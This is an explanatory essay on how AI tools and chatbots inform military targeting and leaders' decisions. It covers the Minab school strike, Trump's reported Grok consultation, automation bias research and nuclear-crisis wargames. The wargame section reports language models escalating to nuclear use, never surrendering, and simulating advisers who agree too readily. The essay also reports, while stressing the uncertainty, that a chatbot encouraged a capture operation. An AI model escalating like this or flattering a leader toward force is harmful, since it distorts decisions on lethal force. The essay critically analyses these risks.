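In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that lawmakers demanded answers again in July. In October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cited both the school and the Chinese ship as examples of AI misuse. CNN's account supports them on the ship. They also asked whether the military had acted on "the faulty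 advice of an AI chatbot" in the school strike, but so far no public evidence shows that a chatbot gave such advice.

### Presidents, prime ministers and ministers

Raskin and Garcia's letter of 29 October, described in Wilkinson (2026), *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, was mainly about President Trump's own use of AI. The letter cites press reports that Trump "spent hours" talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during a meeting with Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. He reportedly asked, among other things, how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026.

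The letter relies on a TechCrunch story from 1 October, which said that Grok had reportedly encouraged the capture. Without a transcript, nobody outside the room can tell whether Grok recommended it, predicted a friendly reaction, or agreed with something Trump had already said. The difference matters for decision agency. A president can ask a chatbot to forecast how Venezuelans would react, and compare the answer with what his intelligence agencies and regional experts expect, without giving up the decision. If he asked it whether to go ahead with the capture, he would be handing over a judgement about the use of force.

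Trump may also have already made up his mind. The United States had been building up forces in the Caribbean since August 2025, so Grok's answer may have changed nothing. It could still have made him more confident, as AI advice did for people in experiments, even when the advice was wrong. An independent second opinion would also be harder to get because the chatbot's owner was in the room and might have had his own views.

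In their letter, Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on how the White House keeps records of its AI use, what contracts it has with suppliers, and how it protects its data. They argued that the president's prompts and the AI's replies are presidential records, which the public owns. As the senior Democrats on committees with Republican majorities, they couldn't force the White House to reply. Wilkinson's article appeared the day they sent the letter and includes no answer from the White House. Even if the briefing took place, it would have left little public trace.

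In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, volunteered to the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, with questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The first question has a factual answer, which his staff could verify by contacting the governments concerned. The second is a kind of reformulation, and a fair one if he also asks it about plans he dislikes.

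Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, was among the Swedish critics who objected, saying that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". Kristersson's spokesman said that the prime minister did not give the chatbots sensitive information, which addresses security but not Dignum's concern about influence. If a prime minister consults the same popular chatbot as his advisers, his opponents and the journalists who question him, they may all share the same blind spots.

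There is fuller evidence about Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In March 2025 New Scientist published some of his ChatGPT conversations, obtained under freedom of information law. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. He was not handing over a government decision with any of these questions, although the answer to the first could shape a policy if nobody checked it.

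These disclosures are a poor guide to how leaders generally use chatbots. Kristersson chose what to reveal, the reports about Trump are second-hand, and Kyle's are the only prompts and replies that are public. Leaders who let a chatbot make their hardest choices also have little reason to say so.

### Friend or foe

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to AI advice on a military task. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice that they believed came from either a human analyst or an AI. They could then change their answers.

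People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent or well tested.

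This pattern is a concern for an organisation that introduces AI quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models. A short course might turn a cautious beginner into an overconfident user. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to different levels of knowledge, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the curve. Their participants were also members of the public who had nothing to lose by shooting down the wrong aircraft.

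### Wargames with language models

Researchers have also used wargames to test what language models recommend in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional confrontation between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the players in the same scenario. The experts and the models agreed broadly, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and the setup of the simulation. When the models simulated a discussion among the players, the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

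Given that last result, a leader who asks a chatbot to argue as several different advisers may get what looks like a cabinet debate but contains only one point of view.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries in a simulation. All five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In a tournament published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender or give way.

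These results don't show that today's models would push a president into war. The models had only the information the researchers gave them and no population to lose, and a game about nuclear crises encourages dramatic moves. The models in Payne's study are also no longer the newest. Governments propose that experts make decisions with a model's advice, and none of the three studies tested that arrangement.

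The wargames suggest that a leader should check a model's facts and also look for options it leaves out. In the case of the Chinese ship, better analysis could have corrected the claim about the cargo, but a leader would still have had to decide whether to board the ship, follow it, or call Beijing.

### The case for speed

Commanders want AI mainly because they have more information than people can read. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that "we oftentimes were leaving a lot of information on the floor" because his command didn't have enough analysts to process it. This is also a good humanitarian argument for AI, because an unread report might be the one that identifies a school.

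Officials also fear falling behind. They argue that the United States may one day have to fight China or another opponent that can decide faster. Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Ross Coffman, a retired general, says rivals are developing weapons that would detect movement and fire automatically.

Supporters of faster targeting usually want to keep people in the final decision. For David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, the important distinction is between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Admiral Brad Cooper made the same distinction about the Iran campaign, saying that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped choose targets but that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI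 Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab.

Petraeus is probably right, which makes Minab a troubling example. A human decision did not protect the school because the person deciding apparently had a false description of the building.

### A final decision on unchecked inputs

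Critics of the military's position argue that a final decision means little if nobody has checked the information behind it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* applies this argument to nuclear weapons. Governments increasingly agree that people should control the decision to use these weapons. According to the article, that agreement draws attention away from the risk that AI elsewhere in the system "may create false confidence in the information" that leaders receive. A president could then think carefully and freely choose to order a nuclear attack in response to something that never happened.

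If the final approver's screen shows the label "naval facility" and coordinates, even an excellent officer will almost certainly miss that the building is a school, and so will a more senior officer looking at the same screen.

Military rules don't fully close this gap. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons, so it wouldn't apply to an analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo. The Pentagon also has general principles that AI systems should be traceable and reliable. But according to Schuler's account of CNN's reporting, different parts of the military use different tools and procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

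Commanders can fairly reply that no general can personally inspect every photograph, and that they depended on other people's unchecked work long before AI. Trusting a competent staff can be reasonable, and a commander who insisted on redoing all the analysis could lose the war. The approver therefore doesn't need to do the check, but somebody must, and the approver needs to know who did it and when. According to the September account, some of the staff in the Minab case were counting on software to do the check.

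The time available for human checks depends on the target. If a missile is approaching a ship, the crew may have only seconds, and the only useful checks are those engineers made when testing the defences. A mobile rocket launcher might leave within minutes. The school, however, had been a school for years, and anyone could have corrected its entry at any time before the war.

More checking might have been possible even during the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated under oath that AI helped the military hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes, but reviewers can work in parallel. An hour is plenty of time to search for a building online, and 21 analysts working at any one time could have spent an hour on each target. Keeping 21 analysts working around the clock would have taken 42 people on 12-hour shifts.

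Finding those people may be the main difficulty. Shanahan said that he could barely fill targeting jobs as early as 2017, after the military had spent two decades focused on counterterrorism. AI could sort information for some analysts and give them time to check it, or the military could use the time saved to strike more targets with the same staff. In that case, AI would only help people reach a bad idea faster, as one of CNN's sources said in a remark quoted by Ynet's *ה-AI טעה בזיהוי* (2026).

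An easier improvement would be to show the approver where each claim came from. A target's entry could give the date of the latest image, name the person who last confirmed what the building was for, and mark any part of the description that a model had written. The New York Times reported that the images behind the Minab strike were seven years old. An officer who saw the images' date next to the words "naval facility" would have had a reason to ask for a new one.
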